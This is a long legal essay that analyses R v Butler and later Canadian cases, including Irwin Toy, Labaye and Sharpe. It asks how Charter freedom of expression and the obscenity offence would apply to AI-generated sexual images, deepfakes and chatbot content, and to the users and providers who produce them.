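# R v Butler and AI-generated sexual material: how Canadian courts justify limits on expression when harm is disputed

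## The Charter, the Butler case and the material at issue

R v Butler is a 1992 Supreme Court of Canada decision on the criminal law of obscenity. It is a leading Canadian authority on whether the state may restrict expression, not only pornography, when experts disagree about whether that expression causes harm. All nine judges agreed that the state may do so, within limits. They accepted that social scientists had not settled whether pornography leads to the mistreatment of women, but they upheld the ban on obscenity because, in their view, Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", meaning a reasonable basis for expecting it.

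The material in Butler was videotapes and magazines, made with cameras and performers and sold in Winnipeg. Generative AI models now produce sexual images, video and text on request, including depictions of invented people and of real people who did not consent. A Canadian law banning such material, or requiring AI companies to block it, would be subject to the same constitutional provisions as Butler's prosecution.

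### Freedom of expression and its limits

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has been part of the constitution since 1982. Section 2(b) guarantees freedom of "thought, belief, opinion and expression", and expressly includes the press and other media. Courts interpret expression broadly, as any activity that conveys or attempts to convey meaning, however offensive the content, according to *Section 2(b)*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the case law. They have counted hate speech, defamatory libel and pornography as expression, but not violence or threats of violence. The guarantee can cover everyone involved in getting a work from its maker to its viewers, including distributors and retailers, which is why the owner of a video shop could rely on it in *R v Butler*.

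The Charter binds governments, not private companies. A company does not limit anyone's Charter rights by choosing to have its chatbot refuse sexual requests, but a statute ordering the company to refuse them may well do so.

A law that restricts expression can still be upheld under section 1 of the Charter, which permits "reasonable limits prescribed by law" that can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The person challenging the law must first show that it infringes a right. The government must then justify the infringement, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies explains in *Oakes Test* (2019). It must do so on the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which means showing that its case is more likely right than wrong. Even if the court upholds the law, the prosecution in a criminal trial must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused broke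 it.

A limit on a right must first be "prescribed by law", which requires a law clear enough to give people and judges an intelligible standard. If the limit meets that requirement, courts apply the Oakes test, a general method for judging limits on rights that the Supreme Court set out in 1986. The test is named after David Oakes, whom police found in London, Ontario, in 1981 with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Under the drug statute of the day, according to the legal magazine LawNow, someone found guilty of possession also faced a conviction for trafficking unless he could prove that he had no such purpose. The Court struck down that rule, finding it irrational to infer trafficking from a very small quantity of drugs. More than 1,700 written decisions have applied the test, according to LawNow.

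The government must satisfy four requirements:

1. Pressing and substantial objective: the purpose of the law must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Rational connection: there must be a causal link between the limit and that purpose.
3. Minimal impairment: the limit must restrict the right no more than is reasonably necessary to achieve the purpose.
4. Proportionate balance of effects: the benefits of the law must outweigh the damage it does to the right.

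A law must meet all four requirements, but some are harder to meet than others. The Supreme Court has called rational connection "not particularly onerous". *Section 1*, a Department of Justice Canada guide, lists only one Supreme Court case, R v K.R.J. in 2016, in which a measure met the first three requirements but failed the fourth, the final balance. Much of the dispute therefore tends to be about minimal impairment.

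The words "demonstrably justified" suggest proof, and courts generally expect cogent and persuasive evidence, but they also accept that some harms are hard to measure. According to the same guide, reason and logic may be enough where the science is inconclusive, or does not exist and could not be developed. Butler is one of the cases behind that rule, and the problem recurs in other fields. In February 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a provincial travel ban from the COVID-19 pandemic in *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). The majority found that the ban infringed the right to move between provinces but that the government had justified it, given what a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) calls "the grave uncertainty at the time". The law firm BLG (2026) notes that the Oakes test already has room for the concerns behind the precautionary principle,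 the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it.

A legislature can also avoid having to justify a limit under section 1 by using section 33, the notwithstanding clause, to declare that a statute will operate despite section 2(b) for renewable periods of up to five years. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Bill 21, a Quebec law that relies on this clause and bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* (Mach, 2026) reported that the ruling leaves few constraints on using section 33, although courts may still issue declarations when it is used. Parliament had not used the clause to shield its obscenity law, so whether that law survived in Butler depended on section 1.

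### The video shop in Winnipeg

Donald Victor Butler opened the Avenue Video Boutique in Winnipeg, Manitoba, in August 1987. He sold and rented "hard core" videotapes and magazines, and sold sexual paraphernalia. Police arrived with a search warrant that month and seized the stock. Butler reopened at the same address in October, and police returned within ten days. Robertson (1992), in *Obscenity*, a paper written for members of Parliament just after the ruling, reports a total of 250 counts of selling obscene material, possessing it for distribution or sale, and exposing it to public view. Prosecutors charged an employee, Norma McCord, together with Butler on 77 of the counts.

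The charges rested on what is now section 163 of Canada's Criminal Code. Subsection (8) deems a publication obscene if one of its dominant characteristics is "the undue exploitation of sex", or of sex combined with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Parliament adopted that wording in 1959. The offence it had enacted in 1892 was aimed at publications "tending to corrupt morals". The newer definition mentions neither morals nor harm, and Parliament left judges to interpret "undue".

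The trial judge found all of the material obscene under the statute. He also held that section 2(b) protected it, and that section 1 would justify punishing only material that mixed sex with violence or cruelty, showed a lack of consent, or otherwise dehumanized the people in it. Eight films met that description, so he convicted Butler on eight counts and acquitted him on the other 242.

The Crown, as the prosecution is called in Canada, appealed against the acquittals, and Butler appealed against his convictions and sentence. On 1 November 1990 the Manitoba Court of Appeal, the province's highest court, convicted him on all counts by three judges to two. According to the headnote to *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1990), Justice Huband, writing for the majority, considered the tapes and magazines devoid of meaning. He concluded that they were therefore not expression, so section 2(b) did not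 protect them and the government had nothing to justify under section 1. Justices Twaddle and Helper dissented. The Supreme Court adopted Twaddle's phrase "reasoned apprehension of harm" fifteen months later.

Butler then appealed to the Supreme Court as of right, meaning that he did not need its permission. By the hearing on 6 June 1991, the case had drawn many interveners, outside parties whom a court allows to present arguments. They included the federal government, several provinces, three civil liberties organisations, the Manitoba association Group Against Pornography, and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF). The civil liberties groups argued that pornography makes people question conventional ideas of sexuality and so has a political side. *r v butler 1992*, the organisation's own summary of the case, describes LEAF's argument that pornography is sex discrimination against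 women, that section 2(b) does not protect some of it at all, and that the social interest in equality justifies any limit on the rest.

The Court gave judgment on 27 February 1992. It had to decide whether section 163 violated section 2(b) and, if so, whether section 1 could justify the violation. Justice John Sopinka, writing for seven of the nine judges, answered yes to both questions, but limited his ruling to the definition in subsection (8). He rejected the Court of Appeal's theory that the material conveyed no meaning. He held that Parliament had infringed freedom of expression by setting out to restrict certain communications because of their content.

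To justify the law under the Charter, Sopinka had to identify a purpose other than enforcing conventional sexual morality for its own sake. In the text reproduced in York University's teaching casebook *Obscenity and Pornography*, he describes the law's "overriding objective" as "not moral disapprobation but the avoidance of harm to society". He divided pornography into three categories, according to whether it involves violence or degrading treatment, and interpreted "undue" so that the offence covered only explicit material that carried a risk of harm. Read this way, the definition was clear enough to count as law and satisfied each part of the Oakes test. Justice Gonthier, joined by Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, agreed that the law was valid but would have applied it slightly more broadly.

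In *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Butler's appeal and ordered a new trial on all charges, including the eight on which he had originally been convicted. The lower courts had judged his stock before the Supreme Court explained what obscenity meant, so a trial court now had to apply the new test. The judgment therefore rules on a statute and does not decide whether any particular tape Butler stocked was obscene.

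If the Court had struck down the definition, Parliament would have struggled to replace it. Attempts to rewrite the obscenity law in 1986 and 1988 had failed, and Robertson observed that feminists and civil libertarians, allies on many other matters, often disagreed on this one.

### The AI material, and the rules that might apply to it

The label "AI-generated sexual material" is too broad to be much use in a legal argument. The films in Butler showed adult performers, but with AI output one has to ask who appears in it and whether that person exists.

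Wholly synthetic images of adults show no real, identifiable person. A user types a description and a model produces a picture or video without a camera or performer. Any harm from what the picture shows must therefore come through its effect on viewers. The usual claim is that it causes attitudinal harm, meaning that exposure changes how viewers think and so how they treat others, especially women.

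A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image of a real, identifiable person that someone has made or altered with AI. When that person is an adult, the main complaint is usually that the image harms her dignity, privacy, reputation or safety. This complaint doesn't depend on a theory about viewers' attitudes. It can sometimes be hard to distinguish a deepfake from an image of an invented person, since a face generated by a model may happen to resemble a real person's.

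Sexual material depicting children is a separate category, whether the child is real or invented. Sopinka distinguished the use of children in 1992, and the following year Parliament added specific offences for such material to the Criminal Code.

Another category is sexual text and chat, which contains no images. It includes stories that a model writes on request and role-play in which a user and a chatbot take turns. The user writes part of it, and often nobody else reads it. A sexual story about a named celebrity belongs in this category rather than with deepfakes, which require an image.

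Legal rules also differ, mainly in whom they apply to and when. Bans on distribution punish people who sell, publish or share material. All the charges against Butler were of this kind, including the possession counts, which alleged that he held his stock to distribute or sell it. Bans on creation or possession also cover someone who generates an image at home and never shows it to anyone. Sopinka stressed that his ruling concerned only public distribution and exhibition.

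Provider duties apply to companies that offer a generative model or a service built on one. A statute might require a provider to refuse certain requests, filter what its model produces, or take material down after a complaint. Such a duty can apply before any particular image exists and even if no one has committed an offence. A single deepfake can fall under all of these rules if a user makes it on a commercial service that does nothing to prevent it, keeps a copy, and posts another online.

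## Whether AI output is protected expression, and how strongly

A court hearing a Charter challenge to a law on AI-generated sexual material would first ask whether the material is expression under section 2(b). The Supreme Court of Canada has made this test very easy to meet for work made by people. The question is harder for pictures and text generated by a model, because it is not obvious that anyone is expressing anything.

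### The Irwin Toy test

The definition of expression as any attempt to convey meaning comes from the 1989 case Irwin Toy v Quebec, in which a toy company argued that Quebec's ban on commercial advertising directed at children under thirteen violated its freedom of expression. Only five judges decided the case, and two of them dissented, but the definition has outlasted other parts of the ruling, according to York University's *A Methodology of Expressive Freedom*.

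The Court gives the example of parking a car, which normally conveys nothing. Parking becomes expressive if an unmarried person parks in a space reserved for the spouses of government employees to protest the policy, and can show that this was the purpose. The exclusion of violence from section 2(b) concerns how someone conveys a meaning, not what the meaning is about, so it covers an assault committed to make a point but not a film about an assault.

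The claimant must also show that the law restricts the expression in its purpose or effect. A law meets the purpose test if the legislature meant to stop people conveying a particular meaning. If the legislature was concerned only with physical consequences, the claimant must show that the law's effect is to restrict expression that serves at least one of three values: the search for truth, participation in social and political decisions, and individual self-fulfilment. The Court said that a ban on handing out pamphlets restricts expression even if the government says it is worried about litter, but a ban on littering does not. The distinction depends on whether the alleged harm lies in a meaning and its influence on people's behaviour, or only in a direct physical result.

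Laws against degrading AI images would fall on the pamphlet side of that line, because the theory of attitudinal harm is about how meaning influences behaviour. A cap on data centres' electricity use would fall on the other side, even if it made image generation more expensive.

### Butler and intentional meaning

Sopinka found two mistakes in the Manitoba Court of Appeal's theory that Butler's films were purely physical activity without meaning. A depiction of sex can convey meaning even though sex itself is physical. The appeal judges had also confused content with form. The form was the medium, whether a film, a magazine or a sexual gadget, and none of those is itself violent. It also didn't matter that the judges saw no "redeeming" meaning in the tapes, because section 2(b) covers meaning whether or not a judge approves of it.

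Sopinka then rejected an argument that bears directly on AI, which was that writing is always an attempt to communicate, whereas film can serve a purpose that is "not significantly communicative". In the extracts reproduced by York University, he reasons that a film-maker consciously chooses images and, in doing so, attempts to convey some meaning, even if the audience is merely aroused or shocked. A blank wall conveys nothing, but if someone deliberately films it, the film "necessarily has some meaning for its author" and is therefore expression. The casebook's editors conclude that whether a work is expression depends on the speaker's intention, not on an outsider's assessment of the work.

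This makes protection almost automatic for anything a person films, draws or writes. But it depends on somebody having chosen the images, and nobody chooses a model's picture the way a director chooses a shot. Sopinka had no reason to consider the consequences of this in 1992.

### The user who writes the prompt

No Canadian court appears to have decided whether a generative model's output is expression. The user has the most straightforward case for claiming the output as their own expression.

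The prompt is plainly expression because a person wrote it. The user's connection to the resulting image is less direct. A photographer sees the subject before taking the picture, whereas a user sees the image only after the model has made it. But users often reject a dozen versions, change the wording and keep the one that matches what they had in mind. They are choosing images, so it is hard to see why Sopinka's reasoning would not apply. The claim to protection is even stronger if the user then publishes the image, having seen exactly what it shows.

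A short prompt leaves far more to the model, but the threshold in Irwin Toy is an attempt to convey meaning, not a minimum amount of creative work. Section 2(b) has no equivalent to the rule in Canadian copyright law that an author must contribute some skill and judgment. Someone who types five words and posts the result to make a joke has probably met the Irwin Toy threshold.

Section 2(b) does not require an audience, so it can cover an image that a user makes for private use and shows to nobody, even though it is less obvious that such an image conveys meaning. In R v Sharpe (2001), a Supreme Court case on possessing child pornography, Chief Justice McLachlin held that section 2(b) extends to possessing expressive material because possession is "integrally related to the development of thought, belief, opinion and expression". The government may still be able to justify limiting that protection.

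Current Canadian debate also tends to focus on users' expression. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would regulate chatbots as well as social media. Under the bill, operators' safety measures must not unreasonably or disproportionately limit "users' expression", according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. The bill's opponents also argue on users' behalf. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, written for a civil liberties group, Neilson warns that AI companies will become over-cautious at the expense of users' expression and access to information.

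### The provider that trains the model

A provider could argue that the output is its own expression because the provider selects the training data, tunes the model's tone and decides what the model will refuse. The closest Canadian authority concerns a different kind of automated system, a facial recognition service that the American company Clearview AI sold to police. Clearview built the service from billions of photographs that its bot collected from the internet. It argued that Alberta's privacy law limited its freedom of expression by generally requiring the consent of the people in the photographs.

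In May 2025 Justice Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench held that gathering pictures with a bot may be protected as expression when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) reports that the bot's gathering expresses nothing by itself. Feasby extended *Sharpe*, reasoning that if possessing expressive material is protected, gathering information in order to express something may be protected too.

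Clearview won little in practice. Feasby found the consent rule too broad, mainly because it would have stopped ordinary search engines from indexing pictures, and he struck words from a regulation to widen an exception. He still upheld the order against the company because a separate provision required a reasonable purpose, and mass facial recognition was not one. The ruling does not bind courts outside Alberta, and it may be overturned on appeal. Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the privacy commissioner's record of the case, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026 but no result.

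If the reasoning stands, it would help a company that offers an image generator, because collecting data, training a model and running the service would all be part of a process that ends with somebody conveying something. Feasby compared Clearview with Google's search engine throughout, but Scassa suggests in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that the scraping used to train generative models might have been a better comparison.

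That still doesn't make the provider the speaker. Clearview meant to tell its customers where else a face appeared online, but a company that runs an image generator usually doesn't know what a particular user will see. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* reports that the bill defines a chatbot service partly by its output, which is "not fully predetermined" by those who develop or operate it. On Butler's reasoning, a provider has a fair claim to be the speaker of what it did choose, such as the personality of a companion chatbot that it tuned for erotic role-play, but a much weaker claim for any one of the many images its generator produces.

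An AI provider may not need to be the author of the output to rely on freedom of expression. Butler sold films that other people had made, and the meaning Sopinka identified was the film-makers'. A provider could similarly present itself as a business that carries its users' expression. If the state prosecuted a provider, the company could also challenge the offence without having any expression of its own at stake. In R v Big M Drug Mart (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a corporation, which can have no religion, to defeat a Sunday-closing charge by showing that the law violated freedom of religion.

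### The audience, and the American contrast

People also have an interest in receiving expression. In Irwin Toy, the Supreme Court valued self-fulfilment both for those who convey a meaning and for "those to whom it is conveyed". Feasby also gave weight to the people who use search engines, and quoted the legal scholar Richard Moon's description of expression as "the joint activity of creating meaning". That description fits an exchange with a chatbot fairly well, although Moon grounds the value of expression in human agency and identity.

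The interest in receiving material seems better suited to reinforcing a user's or provider's claim than to replacing it, because an audience normally receives what someone else has conveyed. A cloud is not expression even if people see a face in it. If an audience's reaction cannot remove a film's meaning, as Sopinka reasoned, it is hard to see how a reaction could supply meaning that no author put there.

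An American judge took almost the opposite position in Garcia v Character Technologies. The mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot he had been talking to. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech.

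Yet Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the output, as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reported. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found this strange, since the company was not the listener and did not seem to claim to be the publisher. The free-speech organisation FIRE thought Conway's analysis was cursory. FIRE also notes, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The parties later settled, so the order remains one trial judge's provisional view.

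American scholars are similarly divided. Aswad (2026) writes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that some argue AI output is protected at least by users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, while others reject that protection. This first stage matters more in the United States, where a finding that something is protected speech can defeat a lawsuit or a statute outright. In Canada, the same finding only moves the argument to section 1. Canadian judges can therefore define expression broadly, and precedent calls for them to do so.

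### Output that nobody asked for

The user's, provider's and viewer's claims to protection can differ when a model produces something unexpected. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of an invented woman in a business suit and the model returns a nude. The user was trying to convey something else, and the provider may have trained the model to avoid this result. A viewer could conceivably be glad to have the picture, but nobody tried to convey it. If Butler requires an intentional author, section 2(b) should not protect this image because it has none.

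That can change later. A user who keeps the nude and posts it as a comment on how models depict women has adopted it, much as the film-maker adopted the wall.

The analysis is different when a companion chatbot steers an ordinary conversation towards sex. The user did not ask for the sexual content, but the provider may well have wanted it, because it designed the character to flirt. The provider, rather than the user, can therefore claim the content as its expression, at least for the behaviour it planned. That claim is awkward, because a company that calls the flirtation its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility for the chatbot's words in another case.

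A law aimed only at unrequested sexual output would therefore be relatively safe from challenge at this stage, but most of the rules under discussion are broader. A statute that makes providers block all degrading images would apply to images that users had carefully described as well as to unrequested ones, and a challenger would base the case on the images users had described.

### How much the expression is worth

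Judges consider the worth of expression once a limit on it has to be justified under section 1. They look at how closely the expression relates to truth, politics and self-fulfilment, and tend to accept limits more readily when the relation is distant. The Attorney General of Ontario argued in Butler that pornography engages only self-fulfilment, and only in its "most base aspect", physical arousal. Sopinka largely agreed, holding that such material "does not stand on equal footing" with expression closely tied to those core values. He repeated the point when he weighed the law's effects at the end of the Oakes test.

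Sopinka added that profit motivates the overwhelming majority of this material. The idea came from a 1990 case about advertising by dentists, in which the court reasoned that a business that may not advertise mainly loses money, a smaller loss than being shut out of politics or art. Sopinka later qualified this, writing that an economic motive does not "of itself, deprive a work of significance" as artistic or personal expression.

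A company that charges a monthly fee for a sexual image generator fits this description closely. Like Butler, it sells much the same sort of product for profit. But even here the argument from profit is weaker than it was. The privacy commissioner urged Feasby to treat Clearview's expression as low in value because it was commercial. Feasby declined to start there, preferring to ask whether the regulation was proportionate to the character of the expression.

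When a hobbyist runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer to make sexual fantasies for private use, nobody is selling anything, so Sopinka's reasoning about profit does not apply. His reasoning about arousal may apply, since that is probably the purpose. Still, Sharpe connects private possession with the development of thought, and the Court has treated private creation more leniently than distribution. If the hobbyist uses a paid service instead, the provider profits, but that should not count against the user, just as a stationer's profit should not count against someone who keeps a diary.

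An artist who uses a model to make explicit work has a stronger claim than either. Sopinka placed artistic expression at the heart of the guarantee and said that courts should resolve doubts in its favour. Selling prints would not change that, given what he said about economic motive. But the artist may have to prove a serious purpose, and courts can infer less about intentions from a finished image when a model supplied much of the detail. Saved prompts and rejected versions could be useful evidence of that purpose.

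A satirist who generates a crude picture of a cabinet minister to attack the minister's policies is taking part in politics, but the minister's interests may still outweigh the picture's political value.

These results depend heavily on whose expression the court is considering. If the provider is the speaker, a sexual image is a commercial product, and Butler's low ranking easily applies. The same image may be a private thought, a work of art or a political attack if the user is the speaker. A government defending a law on AI output would therefore prefer to focus on companies, while a challenger would do better to base its case on a novelist or cartoonist.

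### The objection to ranking

Some scholars think that courts should not rank expression in this way. In *Abstract Principle v. Contextual Conceptions of Harm*, a comment written in the year of the ruling, Cameron argues that the Court treats all expression as equal under section 2(b), whatever its content, but then declares some of it nearly worthless under section 1 because of its content. She argues that this all but settles the outcome, because almost any reason will justify suppressing something that has no value.

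Cameron quotes Justice McLachlin, who made the same point in her dissent in R v Keegstra, the 1990 case in which the Court upheld the criminal ban on hate propaganda by four votes to three. McLachlin argued that someone who begins from the premise that speech is "dangerous and without value" will naturally find that none of the usual reasons for protecting it apply. Justice Sopinka joined that dissent and wrote Butler fifteen months later.

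On this view, ranking expression brings back the moral disapproval that the Court had officially excluded. Sopinka ruled that Parliament may not ban material simply because it offends conventional morality, but calling expression "base" is a moral judgment.

The Keegstra majority replied that treating all expression as equally important would itself be "destructive of free expression values". Justice Wilson had given a fuller reason in a 1989 case about newspaper reports of court proceedings. The harm weighed against expression is always specific, such as injury to a particular group. If judges weigh it against freedom of expression in general, the general principle will nearly always seem more important, and they will have prejudged the case in the other direction. In practice, judges who could not consider value under section 1 would also be tempted to deny that unpleasant material is expression,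 as the Manitoba Court of Appeal did, and the government would then not have to justify restricting it.

The reply shows that value should count, but not that a court may assign a single value to all sexual material. Sopinka could generalise with some confidence because the trade before him was fairly uniform, consisting of businesses that sold explicit tapes and magazines. A single image model, however, may serve a pornographer, a hobbyist, a painter and a satirist. A court could apply his ranking with little adjustment to a law confined to the commercial sale of degrading AI material. If a law covered every sexual image that a model might produce, the government would also need to justify restricting the painter and the satirist.

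## The obscenity test applied to images without performers

Canada's obscenity offence already treats artists differently from pornographers. How the offence applies depends almost entirely on the word "undue" in the statutory phrase "undue exploitation of sex". The judges who interpreted that word were thinking of novels, magazines and films. Whether it covers a picture of a person who does not exist depends on how one reads a few sentences of Butler.

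### How "undue" came to mean harmful

Canadian courts once used an English test from R v Hicklin (1868), which asked whether a publication tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to immoral influences. The Supreme Court dropped it in 1962, when it held in R v Brodie that D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* was not obscene under Parliament's new definition, which covered the "undue exploitation of sex". Over the next thirty years, judges developed three tests for whether exploitation was "undue".

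The best-known test was the community standard of tolerance. Judges asked what Canadians would not tolerate other Canadians seeing, rather than what they would refuse to look at themselves. The standard was national. The prosecution did not have to call evidence about it, and judges could rely on their own sense of what the country would tolerate.

Some courts also asked whether material degraded or dehumanized people. In Towne Cinema (1985), Chief Justice Dickson wrote that the law should be able to treat publications that harm some members of a community as undue, even if the community tolerates them. The remaining test, known as "internal necessities" or the artistic defence, came from Brodie and protected sexual content that a serious work needed for its theme.

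Sopinka complained in Butler that nobody had explained how these tests fitted together, so if a film failed, it was unclear whether the community had found it harmful or merely immoral. Under his solution, set out in the extracts in York University's casebook, a court must decide what the community would tolerate others seeing according to the harm that might follow. The stronger the inference of risk, the less likely the community is to tolerate the material. By harm he meant predisposing people to act anti-socially, for example by mistreating women physically or mentally.

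He then sorted pornography into three categories:

1. Explicit sex with violence, or threats of violence, is almost always obscene.
2. Explicit sex that is not violent but subjects people to degrading or dehumanizing treatment may be obscene, if the risk of harm is substantial.
3. Explicit sex that is neither violent nor degrading is generally tolerated and is not obscene, unless its makers used children to produce it.

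Degrading material is the hardest to judge. Sopinka described it as placing women, and sometimes men, in positions of "subordination, servile submission or humiliation". A performer's apparent consent does not make such a scene acceptable, and he thought it could make the scene worse. In *The Paper Tigress*, Benedet (2015) reads Butler as requiring proof of harm before a court can find degrading material obscene. But Sopinka did not require much proof, since judges could infer the risk of harm from the material itself, with or without other evidence.

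The court considers the artistic defence last, and only if the material would otherwise be obscene. It looks at the sexual content in context and asks whether the work's main object is to exploit sex or whether the content is essential to a wider artistic or literary purpose.

Under this scheme, most sexual images that people generate of invented adults are lawful. A nude, or a picture of two invented adults having ordinary sex, is not obscene, however explicit. As worded, the exception for children would not cover a synthetic picture, because nobody employed a child to make it. Parliament's later child pornography offence avoids this gap because it covers any "visual representation".

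### Labaye and the demand for evidence

Thirteen years after Butler, the Supreme Court returned to the meaning of harm in R v Labaye, a case about conduct rather than pictures. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a Montreal club where members and their guests met for group sex. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case, this took place behind a door with a digital lock, and members had the combination. Prosecutors charged him with keeping a common bawdy-house, which at the time included a place kept for "acts of indecency". Courts had been judging indecency, like obscenity, by what the community would tolerate.

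The lower courts' reasoning shows how flexible that standard was. The majority of the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld his conviction partly because it considered these gatherings orgies rather than swinging, and found that Canadian society does not tolerate orgies. In December 2005 the Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven to two. Chief Justice McLachlin, for the majority, asked how anyone could know what a diverse country would tolerate, especially when most people had never heard of the conduct. She concluded that, in practice, judges and expert witnesses had been applying their own views.

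She replaced tolerance with a two-part inquiry into harm. The first part concerns its nature. The harm must threaten a value that the constitution or a similarly fundamental law recognises, and the earlier cases had produced three kinds:

- harm to people confronted with conduct they did not choose to see, which restricts their autonomy and liberty;
- harm to society, when the conduct predisposes others to act anti-socially;
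- harm to the people who take part.

McLachlin left the list of harms open. Attitudinal harm, the main concern in Butler, falls under harm to society, but she limited it to situations where the public may be exposed to the conduct or material.

Under the second part, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. If it argues that the sexual conduct causes harm by affecting attitudes, it must show both that the conduct leads people to form negative attitudes and that those attitudes create a real risk of anti-social behaviour. McLachlin said courts could not assume this connection and that "vague generalizations" were not enough. The prosecution will usually need expert evidence. A more extreme harm can justify conviction at a lower level of risk, but in sexual cases the harm must still be at least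 probable.

Labaye won easily on this test. Nobody at the club was paid or pressured to be there, and the prosecution had no evidence that the evenings encouraged contempt for women. Justices Bastarache and LeBel dissented. They thought harm was only one of the things a community considers, and that the majority had misread Butler by treating it as the only one.

### How far Labaye governs obscenity

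In Labaye, the majority interpreted only the word "indecency" and did not rule on section 163. But it based its test on the obscenity cases and presented it as completing a shift that began in Butler. Jochelson's *After Labaye* treats the community standard as abandoned for both obscenity and indecency. Jochelson and Gacek's *Reconstitutions of Harm*, a 2019 review of 48 later cases that used Labaye, takes the same view, but found no Supreme Court decision clarifying how the new test works.

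Lower courts have applied the test less consistently. In R c Latreille, a 2007 case about sadomasochistic photographs, the Quebec Court of Appeal applied Labaye and found no harm, partly because few people would see the photographs unwittingly. But it also said they did not exceed what the Canadian community tolerates, a standard Labaye was supposed to have replaced.

A more serious doubt concerns how much Labaye changed. The majority approved of Butler, which let judges infer harm from the material itself. Jochelson asks how the Court could raise the standard of causation while endorsing the case that set the lower one. He suspects that Butler's categories survive intact, so a judge who finds a film degrading will still find the required risk of harm without much help from experts. The later cases support his suspicion to some extent. Jochelson and Gacek found that judges filled gaps in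 the evidence with inference and sometimes treated a harm as too obvious to need an expert.

Labaye also leaves the constitutional question unchanged. It concerns what a prosecutor must prove to convict a particular person, whereas Butler's "reasoned apprehension of harm" concerns what Parliament needs to pass the law. An obscenity statute can therefore be valid on fairly modest evidence even if convictions under it are hard to obtain. A trial judge dealing with AI images would probably begin with Butler's categories, then apply Labaye's two links to anything in the degrading category, and might also mention tolerance.

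### Whether an invented person can be degraded

Butler's middle category covers sex that "subjects people" to degrading treatment. A defendant would argue that the category cannot apply to a wholly synthetic image, because nobody undergoes any treatment.

Some of the older law supports that argument. Before Butler, one of the most widely quoted statements of the standard came from R v Doug Rankine, a 1983 Ontario case about videotapes. According to Benedet, the judge there condemned films in which indignities degrade "the people upon whom they are performed", who were performers. Gonthier observed in Butler that pornography is often evidence of "reprehensible actions in their making". Labaye lists harm to participants separately, and a generated picture has no participants.

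The legal scholar Bruce Ryder, whose work Jochelson summarises, makes a principled version of the same argument. He would punish sexual material only if making it harmed someone or if it met the legal definition of hate propaganda. He considers the claim that fictional depictions corrupt their viewers little more than a modern version of the Hicklin test. Ryder is proposing a reform rather than describing what Butler held, but a defendant could also invoke a rule that courts do apply. If a criminal provision has more than one plausible meaning, courts adopt the one that favours the accused, as Judge Bronwyn Duffy noted in the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026), a case about AI-made nudes.

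The prosecution would reply that the picture is degrading because of what it conveys about women, whether or not the woman shown exists. Several features of Butler support this argument.

If the concern were harm to the performers, their consent would matter a great deal. Sopinka gave it little weight, and his remark that apparent consent can make a scene more degrading only makes sense if he was thinking about the viewer. A scene in which a woman seems to welcome humiliation may teach viewers a worse lesson than one in which she resists it. In a synthetic image, both the woman and her apparent consent are invented.

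Justice Sopinka also defined harm by what the material disposes viewers to do. He compared the "message of obscenity" to hate propaganda, which does not require a photograph of a real victim. He explicitly made the method of production relevant in the exception for material that "employs children in its production", but he attached no such condition to degrading material.

The statute's history also helps the prosecution. *Lady Chatterley's Lover* has no performers, yet in Brodie the Court judged the novel on its merits under this same definition. If obscenity required a real person, the publisher could have won without the Court discussing Lawrence's literary seriousness. The definition also lists violence and cruelty among the "subjects" that a publication may combine with sex, and these subjects can be imaginary.

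The prosecution has the stronger argument here, although no Canadian court appears to have decided the question for synthetic images of adults. Even feminist critics who stressed the harm to performers did not rely on it alone. Catharine MacKinnon wrote in 1984 that pornography's models are "real women to whom something real is being done", but she added this point to an argument about audiences that she thought held without it.

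Even if the prosecution won that point, its case would be narrower. A judge who watches a filmed humiliation may suspect that the woman on screen was hurt, and that suspicion probably sometimes makes it easier to infer a risk to other women. A synthetic image gives no basis for that suspicion, so the case depends entirely on the image's effect on viewers. The prosecutor would need either evidence for both of Labaye's links, on which researchers disagree, or a judge willing to infer them from the image.

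Violent material raises a similar question, because Butler comes close to presuming harm there. Sopinka defined violence to include "actual physical violence". It is hard to believe he meant only real blows, though a defendant could argue it, because that reading would also exempt most violent films, in which actors usually only pretend. But the presumption of harm looks weaker than it did in 1992. Jochelson asks why a staged scene that injures nobody, and that the participants enjoy, should automatically count as harmful, and the Quebec court in Latreille was unwilling to condemn the photographs before it. The case for requiring evidence of harm is at least as strong for a generated picture that cannot have injured anyone.

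Labaye's other two kinds of harm add little to the case against an image that stays with the person who requested it, because there is no participant and nobody has been confronted with it. It also helped Labaye's defence that only people already inclined to group sex took part or watched, and a user who types a detailed description of a degrading scene is presumably inclined that way before the picture appears. But Butler's customers also knew what they were looking for when they entered his hard-core video shop, and Sopinka did not treat their choice as an answer to the charge. An image generator open to anybody with an email address is more like Butler's shop than Labaye's club, which had a code on the door.

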